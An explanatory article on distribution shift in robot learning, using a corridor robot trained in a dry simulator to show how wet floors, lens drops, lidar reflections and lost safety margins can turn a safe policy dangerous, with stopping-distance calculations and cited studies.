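# Robots that meet conditions they were not trained for: distribution shift, unforeseen weather and safety

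## What is distribution shift in a robot?

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a machine-learning system was trained on and the situations it meets in use. Most machine learning relies on training data and new data coming from the same source, so that patterns found in the first also hold in the second. In the physical world, the sources often differ. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) surveys the consequences for robots, which range from poor performance to dangerous failure.

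A wheeled robot has to cross a corridor quickly without hitting the people in it. Its engineers first have it practise in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot, the floor and the people would move, so that collisions hurt nobody. The simulated corridor is dry, but the real one has a door to the outside at one end, and on some days rain blows in, wets the floor and leaves drops on the camera lens.

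In the simulator the robot acquires a policy, the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does. The usual way to get one is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score attached. At each moment the world is in some state: where the robot is, how fast it rolls, where the people are, how well the floor grips. The robot takes an action, such as a command to the brakes. A transition follows, meaning that the state changes, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Then comes a reward, a number that in this case rises a little with every metre of progress and falls steeply with a collision. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

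r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Textbooks call this a Markov decision process, and a partially observable one when, as here, the robot has only camera images and wheel readings from which to infer the state. Grip is the awkward part. No sensor on the robot measures it directly, and in a simulator where grip never varies, nothing in the reward favours a policy that takes it into account.

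No simulator matches the world exactly, and roboticists call the difference the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) divides most of it into a dynamics gap and a perception gap. The dynamics gap is the difference between the next states that the simulator and the world produce from the same state and action. The perception gap is the difference between their sensor readings in the same state. Both are averages over situations in the real environment, so a simulator of a corridor that is dry on most days can have a small average gap and still be badly wrong on the wet days.

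Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, meaning the differences between simulation and the world, from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between a policy's expected total reward in each. Engineers do not need a perfect simulator, since a policy that tolerates the differences will still transfer. But a small performance gap is weak evidence of success on its own, because a robot that never leaves its starting point gets the same low reward in simulation and in the world.

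Training in the actual corridor instead of a simulator would not necessarily have solved the rain problem. If the engineers had trained the robot there during a dry month, its training data would still have included no water when the first storm came.

### The formal definition

The best-known statement of distribution shift as a safety problem is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A model trains on one distribution, p₀, and then runs on a possibly different one, p\*. The paper sets two goals: the model should often perform well on p\*, and there should be some signal when it performs badly, so that the system can act cautiously or ask a person. In the paper's running example, a fictional office-cleaning robot could do a lot of harm by using harsh chemicals that worked well on factory floors, and if it has never encountered a pet, it may try to wash one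 with soap. Amodei and colleagues worried most about errors made with high confidence, because they give no warning. A safety check that depends on a learned model, such as one that judges whether a route is clear, can fail in the same way.

Statisticians write x for the input and y for the right answer. A shift is any case in which the joint distribution p(x, y) differs between training and use, and two special cases are common. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the right answer to each input, described by p(y | x), does not. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then works at night. In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes. Suppose the corridor robot's camera shows a person some way ahead. On a dry floor, the right answer to that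 image may be to roll on and brake in a moment. If the floor is covered by a film of water too thin for the camera to pick up, the right answer to the same image is to brake now. Sinha and colleagues identify this kind of cause, in which an important feature changes without appearing in the inputs.

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. According to Amodei and colleagues, the variance of the resulting estimate becomes very large, or infinite, unless the two distributions are close together. The corridor robot is an extreme case, because its training data contain no wet images to give more weight to. Amodei and colleagues also object that the covariate-shift assumption can't be tested, because few or no correct answers are available to compare with the predictions of a system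 in use. An engineer who wrongly assumes that rain changes only the images may not discover the mistake until the robot has an accident.

### Observation shift and dynamics shift

A robot does more than match answers to inputs, so the definition needs more parts. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break one step of a robot's interaction with the world into five factors, where s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward:

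p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

They define a distribution shift as a change in at least one of the mechanisms behind these factors. The first factor counts as a source of shift only at the start of a run, because each later state results from the previous transition.

| What changes | What that could mean in the corridor |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The robot sets off from beside the open door, where no training run began |
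| Observation | Drops on the lens blur a person or hide one |
| Execution of the policy | A cheaper onboard chip rounds the policy's numbers and alters its commands |
| Transition | The same braking command produces a longer slide |
| Reward | The operator begins to count near misses as failures |

Rain acts mainly through two of these rows, observation shift (a change in what the sensors report) and dynamics shift (a change in what actions cause). *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls roughly the same pair "sensory" and "semantic" anomalies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives a change in tyre friction as an example of the semantic kind. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark for robust learning methods, adds another source of shift, latency, which is the delay between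 a policy's command and its execution.

Hodge and colleagues liken observation shift to covariate shift, and dynamics shift can similarly be likened to concept shift, but these analogies are loose. If a raindrop hides a person from the camera, the image shows an empty corridor. In training, the robot was right to drive on when it saw that image, but now it should stop. The correct response to the same input has changed, which is concept shift, even though the floor may be dry and the robot's dynamics unchanged.

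Wibowo and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. At first, an agent starts 70% of its runs on the left and the rest on the right, and its camera reports the side correctly. Later, only 30% of runs start on the left, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so the distribution of observations is unchanged, but each image now shows the wrong side. The change can be detected from the data only when the agent acts and its movements appear reversed. A check of camera images alone would miss this shift, and it would miss the invisible film of water for the same reason.

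A claim that a robot is robust therefore needs to state which changes it covers. Wibowo and colleagues tested three standard learning algorithms in a simple grid world and found that the algorithms' ranking depended on which factor they changed, and that no algorithm was best under every change. Real robots work in far more complex conditions than a grid world, but the same reasoning applies to them. For example, a policy's success with a thousand kinds of blurred image is not evidence that it can handle slippery floors.

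### Why a robot is not an image classifier

An image classifier processes separate pictures, and a mistake on one does not affect the next. Sinha and colleagues describe two ways in which a robot differs.

A robot's inputs come in runs of similar conditions. Engineers typically train a vision model on shuffled images from many trips in varied weather, but a single trip usually has one kind of weather. Suppose the corridor engineers had included one wet image in every hundred, and that the robot's person detector misses half the people in the wet images and nobody in the rest. On a shuffled test set with the same mix, it would miss about one person in two hundred. On a wet trip it would miss about half the people, so the test average, though accurate, would be a poor guide to the risk that day.

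The other is that the robot's actions affect what it senses next. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone that flies slowly and cautiously while it gathers data about how others around it behave. If it then flies aggressively based on what it learned, it enters situations the data do not cover, and its predictions may become dangerously inaccurate. In the corridor, one slide on a wet patch can leave the robot close to a wall and facing the wrong way, a position it rarely or never reached in training, and the policy has to recover from there. Wibowo and colleagues would not count the unfamiliar position as a further shift, only as an effect of the changed floor. Their usage is tidier for experiments, but the broader usage seems better for safety because the policy faces an unfamiliar situation whatever the cause.

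Sinha and colleagues at Stanford argued from these observations that engineers should judge the whole robot, not just the learned model. A drone that misses an unfamiliar breed of bird in the distance makes the same kind of error as one that misses a nearby tree, but the consequences are very different. Whether the robot in the corridor is dangerous on wet days depends on its speed, its brakes and how soon it gets a clear image, as well as on the drop in its detector's accuracy. A robot must always do something, even after a warning that its model is unreliable, and the substitute action can also be dangerous. For example, a drone that lands whenever its vision fails may land on a busy road.

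This wider view makes safety harder to assure. Engineers generally cannot list everything in the surroundings that affects a learned component, and Sinha and colleagues conclude that provable safety guarantees are virtually impossible without restrictive assumptions. Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not offer a method. Still, the need to consider the full system is hard to dispute, since people's safety depends on how the whole robot behaves.

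### Foreseen and unforeseen shifts

Whether anybody saw a shift coming is a separate matter from which factor it changes. For the corridor robot there are three possibilities.

Even if the engineers included wet floors and blurred images in the simulator, a wet day can still be a distribution shift if rain was rarer or milder in training than it is in use. Hodge and colleagues give the example of rain heavier than the maximum anticipated at design time.

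Or the engineers may have known that rain could come in through the door but left it out because they thought simulating water was too much trouble and assumed that somebody would keep the door shut.

In other cases, nobody thought of the shift beforehand. For example, rainwater might dissolve floor-cleaner residue into a slick film, and low sun through the doorway might turn the film into a mirror, so that the camera picks up people who are not there. A shift is unforeseen in the strict sense only if it is absent from both training and the list of hazards, so ordinary rain through a visible door does not count.

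Rain that the engineers left out of training and a film that nobody imagined are equally new to the policy. But people can guard against a hazard they have listed, such as rain, by fitting a sensor to the door or keeping the robot parked on wet days. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter with a hard-coded manoeuvre that overrides its policy close to the ground, and note that this approach works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance.

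The popular terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" blur the difference between expecting an event and writing software to handle it. *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour* (2014) defines a known unknown as an event that designers knew might happen and for which software exists, and an unknown unknown as one that they neither expected nor wrote software for. Rain that engineers knew about but wrote no software for fits neither definition, and this may well be the most common of the three cases.

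Marron (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argues that no amount of care could eliminate the unforeseen kind of shift, because new inventions keep appearing, people use the same system in very different places, and several events that designers overlooked can occur together, as with the cleaner and the sunlight. Safety engineers for road vehicles work from a similar premise. ISO's standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards that arise when no component is faulty but the system's specification or performance falls short, and it has separate chapters for known and unknown scenarios. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, engineers must show that the vehicle behaves safely in the known scenarios and that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones. Although the standard does not cover corridor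 robots, the same two requirements suit them, and the second is much harder to meet.

### When a shift becomes a safety risk

Many shifts do no harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that a difference in distributions does not by itself establish failure, but that changes in rare, consequential cases may matter even when average performance holds steady. In the rain, the corridor robot might cross at half speed and lose its owner some time, or it might slide into somebody, who may lose the use of a knee. The total reward combines both outcomes in one number, so enough slow crossings can lower it as much as an injury does, and we cannot tell from a performance gap which happened.

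The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, directs the European Commission to assess categories of machine by the probability and severity of harm. The criteria include whether the harm is reversible, how many people it could affect, how often and for how long they are exposed, and how likely they are to avoid or limit it. Most of the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and according to *Machinery Regulation* (2024), a guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the EU intends it to address the risks of new technologies, including autonomous mobile machinery. The Commission applies these criteria to whole categories of machine, but they are also easy to apply to a single robot in one building. A heavy robot does more damage than a light one, and a person walking away from it has little chance to step aside. Exposure may also rise with the shift, if people come indoors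 to shelter on the same days that the floor is wet.

The main difference between the corridor and the simulator is that harm in the corridor can't be undone. In the simulator, a collision lowers the robot's reward and the next run begins with everyone unhurt. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, stress that the physical world has no simple reset. They ask that a household robot keep to its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations even when it cannot complete its task. By that standard, the corridor robot may fail to arrive, but it must not hit anyone. One of their examples is a floor with less friction than expected, where the safe outcome is to "compensate or stop," though stopping also takes longer on a wet floor.

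## What does rain change for a robot?

When it rains, the corridor robot has to deal with a wet, reflective floor, puddles, drops on its lens, interference with its laser and depth sensors, and people who walk differently. Some of these changes are dynamics shifts, others are observation shifts, and puddles are both.

### Less grip

Loss of grip is a dynamics shift. Engineers describe grip with the friction coefficient μ, the ratio of the greatest grip force to the force pressing two surfaces together. On a level floor the pressing force is the robot's weight, mg, where m is its mass and g is 9.81 m/s². The brakes can therefore slow it with a force of at most μmg. To stop, the robot has to lose its kinetic energy, ½mv², and a force of μmg acting over a distance d removes μmgd. Setting the two equal gives the stopping distance:

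d = v²/(2μg)

The mass cancels, so a heavy robot can stop as quickly as a light one.

Suppose the corridor robot travels at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and that μ is 0.7 on the dry floor and 0.25 on the wet one. It needs 0.16 m to stop when dry and 0.46 m when wet. In the dry simulator, its policy learned to brake 0.30 m from a person, which leaves 0.14 m to spare. If it brakes at the same distance on the wet floor, it reaches the person at √(v² − 2μg × 0.30), or about 0.88 m/s. To stop in time, it would have to approach at about 1.2 m/s or slower. These figures assume a level floor, a person who stands still, and brakes that hold every wheel exactly at the limit of its grip, which real brakes often fail to do.

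A mathematical proof of safety depends on the same friction value. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) derives a verified minimum distance to obstacles from the robot's speed, acceleration, braking and control cycle time. The corridor robot can brake at up to 6.9 m/s² when dry but only 2.5 m/s² when wet, so a proof that uses the dry figure does not apply in wet conditions.

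Reaction delay adds to the distance, because the robot has to capture an image, process it and send a command before the brakes take hold at the 0.30 m gap. *AnyUser* (2026), which describes a domestic robot that follows users' sketches, adds speed times a delay of 0.10 s to the braking distance, plus a margin of 0.10 m for sensor error. With those allowances, the corridor robot needs 0.41 m on the dry floor and 0.71 m on the wet one.

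At low speeds, the delay can matter more than the grip. In *Stopping the Mobile Robotic Vehicle at a Defined Distance from the Obstacle*, a small robot's braking distance on smooth concrete rose almost in proportion to its speed rather than to its speed squared, as expected if delays and gentle programmed braking set the distance. With a 0.10 s delay, the corridor robot on a dry floor travels farther during the delay than during braking if its speed is below about 1.4 m/s. On the wet floor, that threshold drops to about 0.5 m/s.

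### Are the two friction values realistic?

The dry value is well supported. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) reports a measured friction coefficient of 0.69 ± 0.03 for a small robot car on ceramic tile.

Friction varies much more from floor to floor when the floors are wet. Sudoł, Małek and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes a Floor Slippery?*, pulled rubber sliders across six kinds of ceramic tile, dry and wet. Friction on one semi-polished tile fell from 0.71 to 0.28, close to the corridor's values, while on two others it barely changed. The tile with the best grip when dry had the worst when wet, and surface roughness did not predict the results. An engineer who has tested a floor only when dry therefore knows little about how it will behave in the rain.

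The corridor robot needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.38 to stop from 1.5 m/s within 0.30 m. Three of the six tiles fell below that when wet. The last column of the table shows the results of the stopping formula for four of the tiles.

| Floor | Dry μ | Wet μ | Wet result if the brakes take hold at 0.30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor example | 0.70 | 0.25 | Hits at 0.88 m/s |
| Semi-polished tile | 0.71 | 0.28 | Hits at 0.78 m/s |
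| Tile polished before firing | 0.95 | 0.15 | Hits at 1.17 m/s |
| Tile polished after firing | 0.60 | 0.51 | Stops |
| Unpolished glazed tile | 0.58 | 0.58 | Stops |

Most other measurements show a smaller loss of friction. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Contact Method for Detecting and Evaluating the Non-Motor Use of Sidewalks*, tested ten pavements in Shanghai. Water reduced the coefficient of friction from 1.10 to 0.85 on one stone surface and only from 0.514 to 0.503 on a drainage block. Two tiled pavements had a coefficient of only 0.35 when dry, so the corridor robot would hit somebody there at about 0.44 m/s even without rain. *Development and validation of the TexCoMP model* used a very thin film of water (10 mL per square metre), which lowered the coefficient from 0.65 to 0.58 on the roughest tile and from 0.50 to 0.42 on the smoothest. For rubber on asphalt, *Sealing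 is at the Origin of Rubber Slipping on Wet Roads* calculated a loss of about 30%. The corridor's loss of nearly two-thirds is a bad case, plausible for a polished floor but too pessimistic for many others.

Most of the tile figures also come from devices that imitate shoes, and a robot's tyres may grip differently. When Sudoł's team switched from rubber to leather sliders, the worst tile's wet coefficient rose from 0.15 to 0.38. *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) avoids this problem by testing with the robot's own tyres. The robot drives at top speed, reversing every two seconds, while its sensors record how much it slips. The corridor engineers could run the same test on their floor, once with the door shut and once after a storm.

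### A legged robot on oil and ice

Slippery ground can also make a robot damage itself. In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a six-legged robot weighing about 30 kg. They covered foam padding with oil-coated plastic film, wrapped the robot's feet in plastic sheeting, and commanded it to walk at 1 m/s.

The team ran the same learned policy through two different low-level controllers. The simple one drove each joint towards the position output by the policy. With it, the robot took about a second to approach the target speed and never quite held it. After about eight seconds it slipped badly, exceeded its torque limits and had a joint collision. The other controller recalculated the joint torques 500 times a second, subject to limits on torque and joint position and to a model of friction between foot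 and ground. With this one, the robot reached the target speed within 0.3 s, rolled by less than 0.03 radians, and had no collisions or torque violations.

Wang and colleagues then varied the assumed friction coefficient in the second controller. Without the friction constraint, a foot slipped 6 mm and the effective stride was only 0.18 m. As they lowered the assumed coefficient from 0.5 to 0.2 and then 0.1, the foot slipped less and the effective stride grew longer. So a policy that is unsafe on a slippery floor may be usable there if a controller beneath it limits the forces it can command, provided the limit suits the floor.

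The evidence from the film is a detailed recording of the robot's movements rather than many repeated trials. The robot also crossed an ice rink and deep snow with the constrained controller, but the paper gives no slip measurements for either. A slip is also less likely to make a six-legged robot fall than a two-legged one.

### Standing water

A puddle changes both what the robot senses and what happens when it moves. Deep water can drag on the wheels, reduce the weight pressing them to the floor, or get into the motors. But a deep puddle and a shallow one can look alike from above, so the robot may be unable to tell from an image whether to cross. Driverless taxis faced a larger version of this problem on flooded roads in 2026.

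Still water also causes false readings in lidar, a sensor that measures distances with reflected laser light. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026), a study of boats that locate themselves by lidar, found that a calm river often made objects above the surface appear mirrored beneath it. The reflections were geometrically consistent with real shoreline, so the software could not reliably reject them from a single scan. Rougher open water caused less trouble. A still puddle in the corridor could similarly make the robot detect a drop in the floor that isn't there.

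### Drops on the lens

Rain changes the images a robot's camera records, which is an observation shift. According to the survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), falling drops scatter and refract light before it reaches the camera, which smears the edges of objects, and drops on the lens put parts of the image out of focus.

Rain can drastically reduce a robot's ability to detect people. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, recorded a pedestrian with a car's camera for 100 seconds in each condition. Their software found the pedestrian in 100% of frames in dry weather and 8.3% in rain. A nozzle that blew a curtain of air across the lens raised the rain figure to 41.6%, which suggests that water on the lens caused much of the loss. But the detector,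 YOLOv4-tiny, is small and old, and the paper gives no rain rate, so the numbers may differ for other detectors or in lighter or heavier rain.

Newer detectors lose less performance in rain, at least on a test track. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drove a car towards a dummy pedestrian under artificial rain. They estimated how far away each of five detectors could reliably find the dummy, averaged over several standards of reliability. In daylight, rain shortened that distance for four of the five.

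| Detector | Clear | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 25.3 m | 18.7 m |
| Grounding DINO | 22.4 m | 12.6 m |
| DyHead | 22.4 m | 20.8 m |
| YOLOX | 13.5 m | 8.0 m |
| GLIP | 27.4 m | 34.5 m |

GLIP's improvement shows that the effect of rain depends on the detector. The paper also reports the rain's intensity inconsistently, giving 64 mm/h in the main text and nominal rates of 20 and 40 mm/h in the supplement.

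A shorter range like this matters far more for a car than for the corridor robot. At 1.5 m/s, the robot has more than five seconds to react even if its range is only 8 m. A water drop that hides a person completely is more dangerous for the robot than a shorter range, because the person may stay hidden until the robot is very close.

Rain can also turn an uncertain detection into a wrong one. *GSRAIN* (2026) adds artificial rain of 0 to 13 mm/h to simulated driving scenes. As the rain grew heavier, one detector's confidence that a truck was a truck fell from 0.63 to 0.41, and at 8.5 mm/h the detector labelled it a car. Another detector had the wrong label from the start and became more confident in it as the rain increased, which is the kind of error that most worried Amodei and colleagues.

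### False and missing distances

Rain also causes observation shifts in lidar and depth cameras, which measure distance directly and could serve as a backup for an ordinary camera. Drops in the air reflect some laser light back to the sensor and weaken the echoes from objects behind them. *RESOLVE* (2026), a roadside dataset, reports that even a high-resolution lidar missed some targets at close range in rain. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), a dataset made with artificial rain, describes noisier measurements in heavier rain.

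Lidar data does not always get steadily worse as rain gets heavier. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier lidar experiments. In one, at 0 to 50 mm/h, the lidar recorded fewer points and weaker echoes as rain increased. In another, at 20 to 40 mm/h, the echoes weakened but the number of points changed little. In a third, at 20 to 120 mm/h, the number of points fell and then partly recovered at the highest rate, apparently because the nozzles produced different drops. The stated rain rate can also be wrong. At one test site, a setting of 50 mm/h produced only about 31 mm/h. Xia and colleagues also note that rain generally affects radar less than cameras or lidar.

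For an indoor robot, reflections from the floor may be worse than drops in the air. Tsai (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, tested a wheeled robot with a depth camera around polished floors, glass and glossy tiles. Missing depth readings rose from 1.2% with no glare to 45.2% with severe glare, and false spikes rose from 0.5% to 27.6%. The robot's map filled with obstacles that did not exist. Emergency stops rose from 0.12 to 6.84 per 10 m travelled, and the share of successful trips fell from 100% to 28.6%.

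Tsai's remedy, a small network that estimates which readings are reliable, brought the success rate back up to 91.4%. But all these tests were on dry surfaces, and Tsai says the remedy may fail on wet, reflective floors. If the network classifies most of the view as unreliable, it can leave real obstacles off the map, and the robot may then drive into them rather than stop unnecessarily.

Lidar can produce "ghosts", false objects created by light that bounces off glass, water or metal. Ghosts are harder to filter out when the robot is moving. According to *Ghost-FWL* (2026), older filters compare a ghost with the real object it mirrors, but a moving robot's lidar rarely has both in view at once.

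### People in the rain

People's movements are part of how a robot's surroundings change from one moment to the next, so a change in how people move is a dynamics shift. People coming in from the rain may hurry, look down, or slip. The shoe tests are direct evidence on slipping. By a British pendulum standard, all six of Sudoł's tiles had a low slip risk when dry, but when wet, three had a high risk and one a medium risk.

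Longer stops also give people more time to move into the robot's path. At 1.5 m/s, the corridor robot takes 0.22 s to stop on the dry floor and 0.61 s on the wet one. A person hurrying towards it at 2 m/s covers 0.44 m during the dry stop and 1.22 m during the wet one.

Rainwear also changes what a robot observes, though not always harmfully. Jiang and Shi's team put a plastic poncho on their dummy to keep it dry and found that the poncho made the dummy easier to see.

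### Why the effects combine

On a wet day, the robot may recognise a person later and need more room to stop. If it processes ten images a second, one missed image delays braking by 0.10 s, during which the robot travels 0.15 m. Braking then begins 0.15 m from the person instead of 0.30 m.

| Floor | Brakes take hold at | Result | Kinetic energy left at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.30 m | Stops with 0.14 m to spare | None |
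| Dry | 0.15 m | Hits at 0.44 m/s | 8% |
| Wet | 0.30 m | Hits at 0.88 m/s | 35% |
| Wet | 0.15 m | Hits at 1.23 m/s | 67% |

A wet floor and a delay together leave more energy in the collision than the sum of what each leaves alone. On the dry floor, the robot has 0.14 m to spare, which covers almost all of the distance it travels during the delay. The wet floor leaves no spare distance, so the delay adds directly to the force of the collision. The highest safe speed falls from about 1.2 m/s to about 1.0 m/s.

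Assuming only one missed image is optimistic. Sabry and colleagues measured a detection rate of 8.3%. If each image were an independent chance at that rate, a robot would need about twelve images on average to make a detection and would travel 1.8 m while waiting. Drops tend to stay in place, so a real run of misses could be longer.

Poor vision can cause collisions even without a loss of grip. In GSRAIN's driving tests, which simulated only the visual effects of rain, the car collided at rainfall rates of 8.5 and 12.0 mm/h when another vehicle cut in front of it. False obstacle detections can also trigger needless emergency stops, and each one on a wet floor risks a slide.

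Ordinary datasets make these combinations hard to study. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that the "rain" label in nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, does not give the rain's intensity or distinguish falling rain from a wet road. An engineer who sorts recordings by that label cannot tell how much of a failure came from water in the air and how much from water on the ground.

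## Why can a policy that was safe in training become dangerous?

Braking 0.30 m from a person worked for the corridor robot in the dry simulator, but it causes a collision on the wet floor. A policy that behaved well in training can become dangerous in use for four reasons. Training removes safety margins that slow the robot down, small errors lead to situations the robot never practised, the policy gives no warning when it meets a situation it can't handle, and its inputs may lack information it needs to act safely.

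### Why training removes safety margins

Training maximises the expected total reward. A safety margin lowers that reward by taking time and raises it by preventing collisions. Suppose the robot must cross a 30 m corridor, and it loses 1 point for each second it takes and 100 points for a collision. At 1.5 m/s, it crosses in 20 s. At 1.2 m/s, about the highest speed from which it could stop in time on a wet floor, it takes 25 s. The slower crossing loses 5 more points, so it raises the expected reward only if it prevents a collision on more than one crossing in twenty. In the simulator, where the floor is dry, the slower speed prevents no collisions, so training favours the faster policy.

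Even a million-point penalty for collisions would not teach the policy to slow down, because slowing down prevents no collisions in the simulator and loses 5 points.

The robot keeps 0.14 m to spare on the dry floor. Training would preserve that margin only if something in the simulator, such as slight sensor noise or people stepping forward, sometimes used it up. The margin therefore depends on which dangers the simulator included, and it did not include slippery floors. A half-trained policy might brake earlier, but further training would tend to remove the extra distance.

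*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) explains that standard algorithms ignore risk unless designers choose an objective that penalises it, so the best policy in training may fail after a slight change in the environment.

### The lava-world experiment

Leike's team at the AI company DeepMind tested this kind of failure in "lava world", a small grid in which a program, called the agent, moves one cell at a time. The agent has to reach a goal on the far side through a safe passage between two areas of lava. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. If it steps into lava, it loses points and the run ends. The shortest route in training passes right beside the lava.

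*Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* describes agents that trained on one layout and were tested on another, where the passage had moved up or down by one cell. This change could put lava on the route the agents had learned. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) compared it to training in sunshine and then having to cope with rain.

The team tested two leading algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow. It trained each for a million steps, with 20 random starting points for the learning process, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. On the changed grid, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C averaged −78.5, compared with about 40 for a good run. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. An agent that bumps into a wall for a full run loses more points than one that quickly falls into the lava, so it is impossible to tell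 from these averages how often the agents fell in.

Thin margins can explain the falls, but not the wall-bumping. The agents' input included the whole grid, with the lava in its new position, but an agent trained on only one layout can get a perfect score by memorising a route, without learning to avoid lava in general. Leike and colleagues suggested two solutions: a policy that senses the lava and reacts to it, or one that stays as far as possible from the lava in the training layout. The second also gives some protection against changes the sensors miss, such as a thin film of water.

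Training on more layouts helps, but agents can still fail after training on a thousand. In the follow-up *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues trained agents on up to 1,000 random 5 × 5 grids, each with one lava cell. Standard agents that performed perfectly on the training grids still stepped into lava on new ones. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks made this much rarer, as did adding a classifier that blocked moves it predicted to be fatal, though the classifier sometimes stopped the agent from reaching the goal.

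Averaging did not clearly help in CoinRun, a more complex platform game where a bad jump lands the agent in lava several steps later. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this delay made the danger harder to learn. The corridor robot has the same difficulty, because once it starts to slide, it may be too late to avoid a collision. All the grids also had the same rules of movement, so even perfect performance on new layouts would not have shown that an agent could handle a change in grip.

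Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models from 2025 a text version of lava world without explaining the goal or the danger. It was the hardest of the four robustness tasks they tried.

| Model | Average score (maximum about 40) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 |

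These models had not first trained on the original layout, so the scores mostly measure how well they read an unfamiliar grid. Smaller models did well after Çağatan and Zhao trained them directly on the task. But Leike's team had warned that training on many variants of lava world would make it a much weaker test of generalisation. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a later version of the task as the basis for programs that generate new test grids.

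### How small errors grow

Researchers have studied compounding errors most closely in imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying an expert. The robot's training data cover only the states the expert visited. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains, a small error can take the robot to a state the expert would rarely reach, where it is more likely to make another error. In DAgger, a standard remedy, the learned policy controls the robot, and the expert gives the right action for each state it reaches. The robot then retrains with those answers added to its training data.

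Without such help, a simple imitator's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. This can happen even in a system where disturbances would die out by themselves. Their proof uses two systems that respond differently to the same actions, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy would destabilise the other system, and the imitator has too little data to tell which system it is in. If it copies the expert closely, it will destabilise one of the two.

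In a simulation of one such system, a policy that did nothing had smaller errors than any of the learned policies. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to limit the growth of errors. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better, as did diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states can also prevent the problem.

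The corridor robot learned by trial and error in a simulator, so it has practised recovering from its own mistakes, but only on a dry floor. On the wet floor, a sharp turn away from a wall may start another slide, even though it would have been a good recovery in training.

### How much does a nearly perfect simulator guarantee?

A simple bound shows how much risk small differences between simulator and reality could add. Imagine running the same policy in the simulator and in the real corridor, from the same starting state, for T steps. Suppose that whenever the two runs are in the same state, their next states differ with probability at most ε. The chance that they still match after one step is at least 1 − ε, and after T steps it is at least

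(1 − ε)^T

While the runs match, a failure in one is also a failure in the other. The real run can therefore fail only if the simulated run fails too or if the two have separated at some point. This gives

P(failure in reality) ≤ P(failure in simulation) + 1 − (1 − ε)^T

If the robot makes ten decisions a second, a 30 m crossing at 1.5 m/s takes 200 steps. In 1,000 steps it travels 150 m, or five crossings. The table shows how much the last part of the formula adds to the simulated failure rate.

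| Largest chance of a mismatch per step (ε) | Added over 200 steps | Added over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

So even if the simulator is right at 999 steps out of 1,000 and the robot never fails in it, the bound guarantees only that the real failure rate over five crossings is at most 63%. For the bound to fall to 1%, the simulator could be wrong at no more than about one step in 100,000.

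This reasoning is a version of the simulation lemma. Older proofs added up the errors from each step, which in this example gives 100% after 1,000 steps and impossible values after that. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) instead tracked how much the simulated and real distributions of states overlap. They showed that at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step. They also constructed an example in which the error in expected reward equals the resulting limit.

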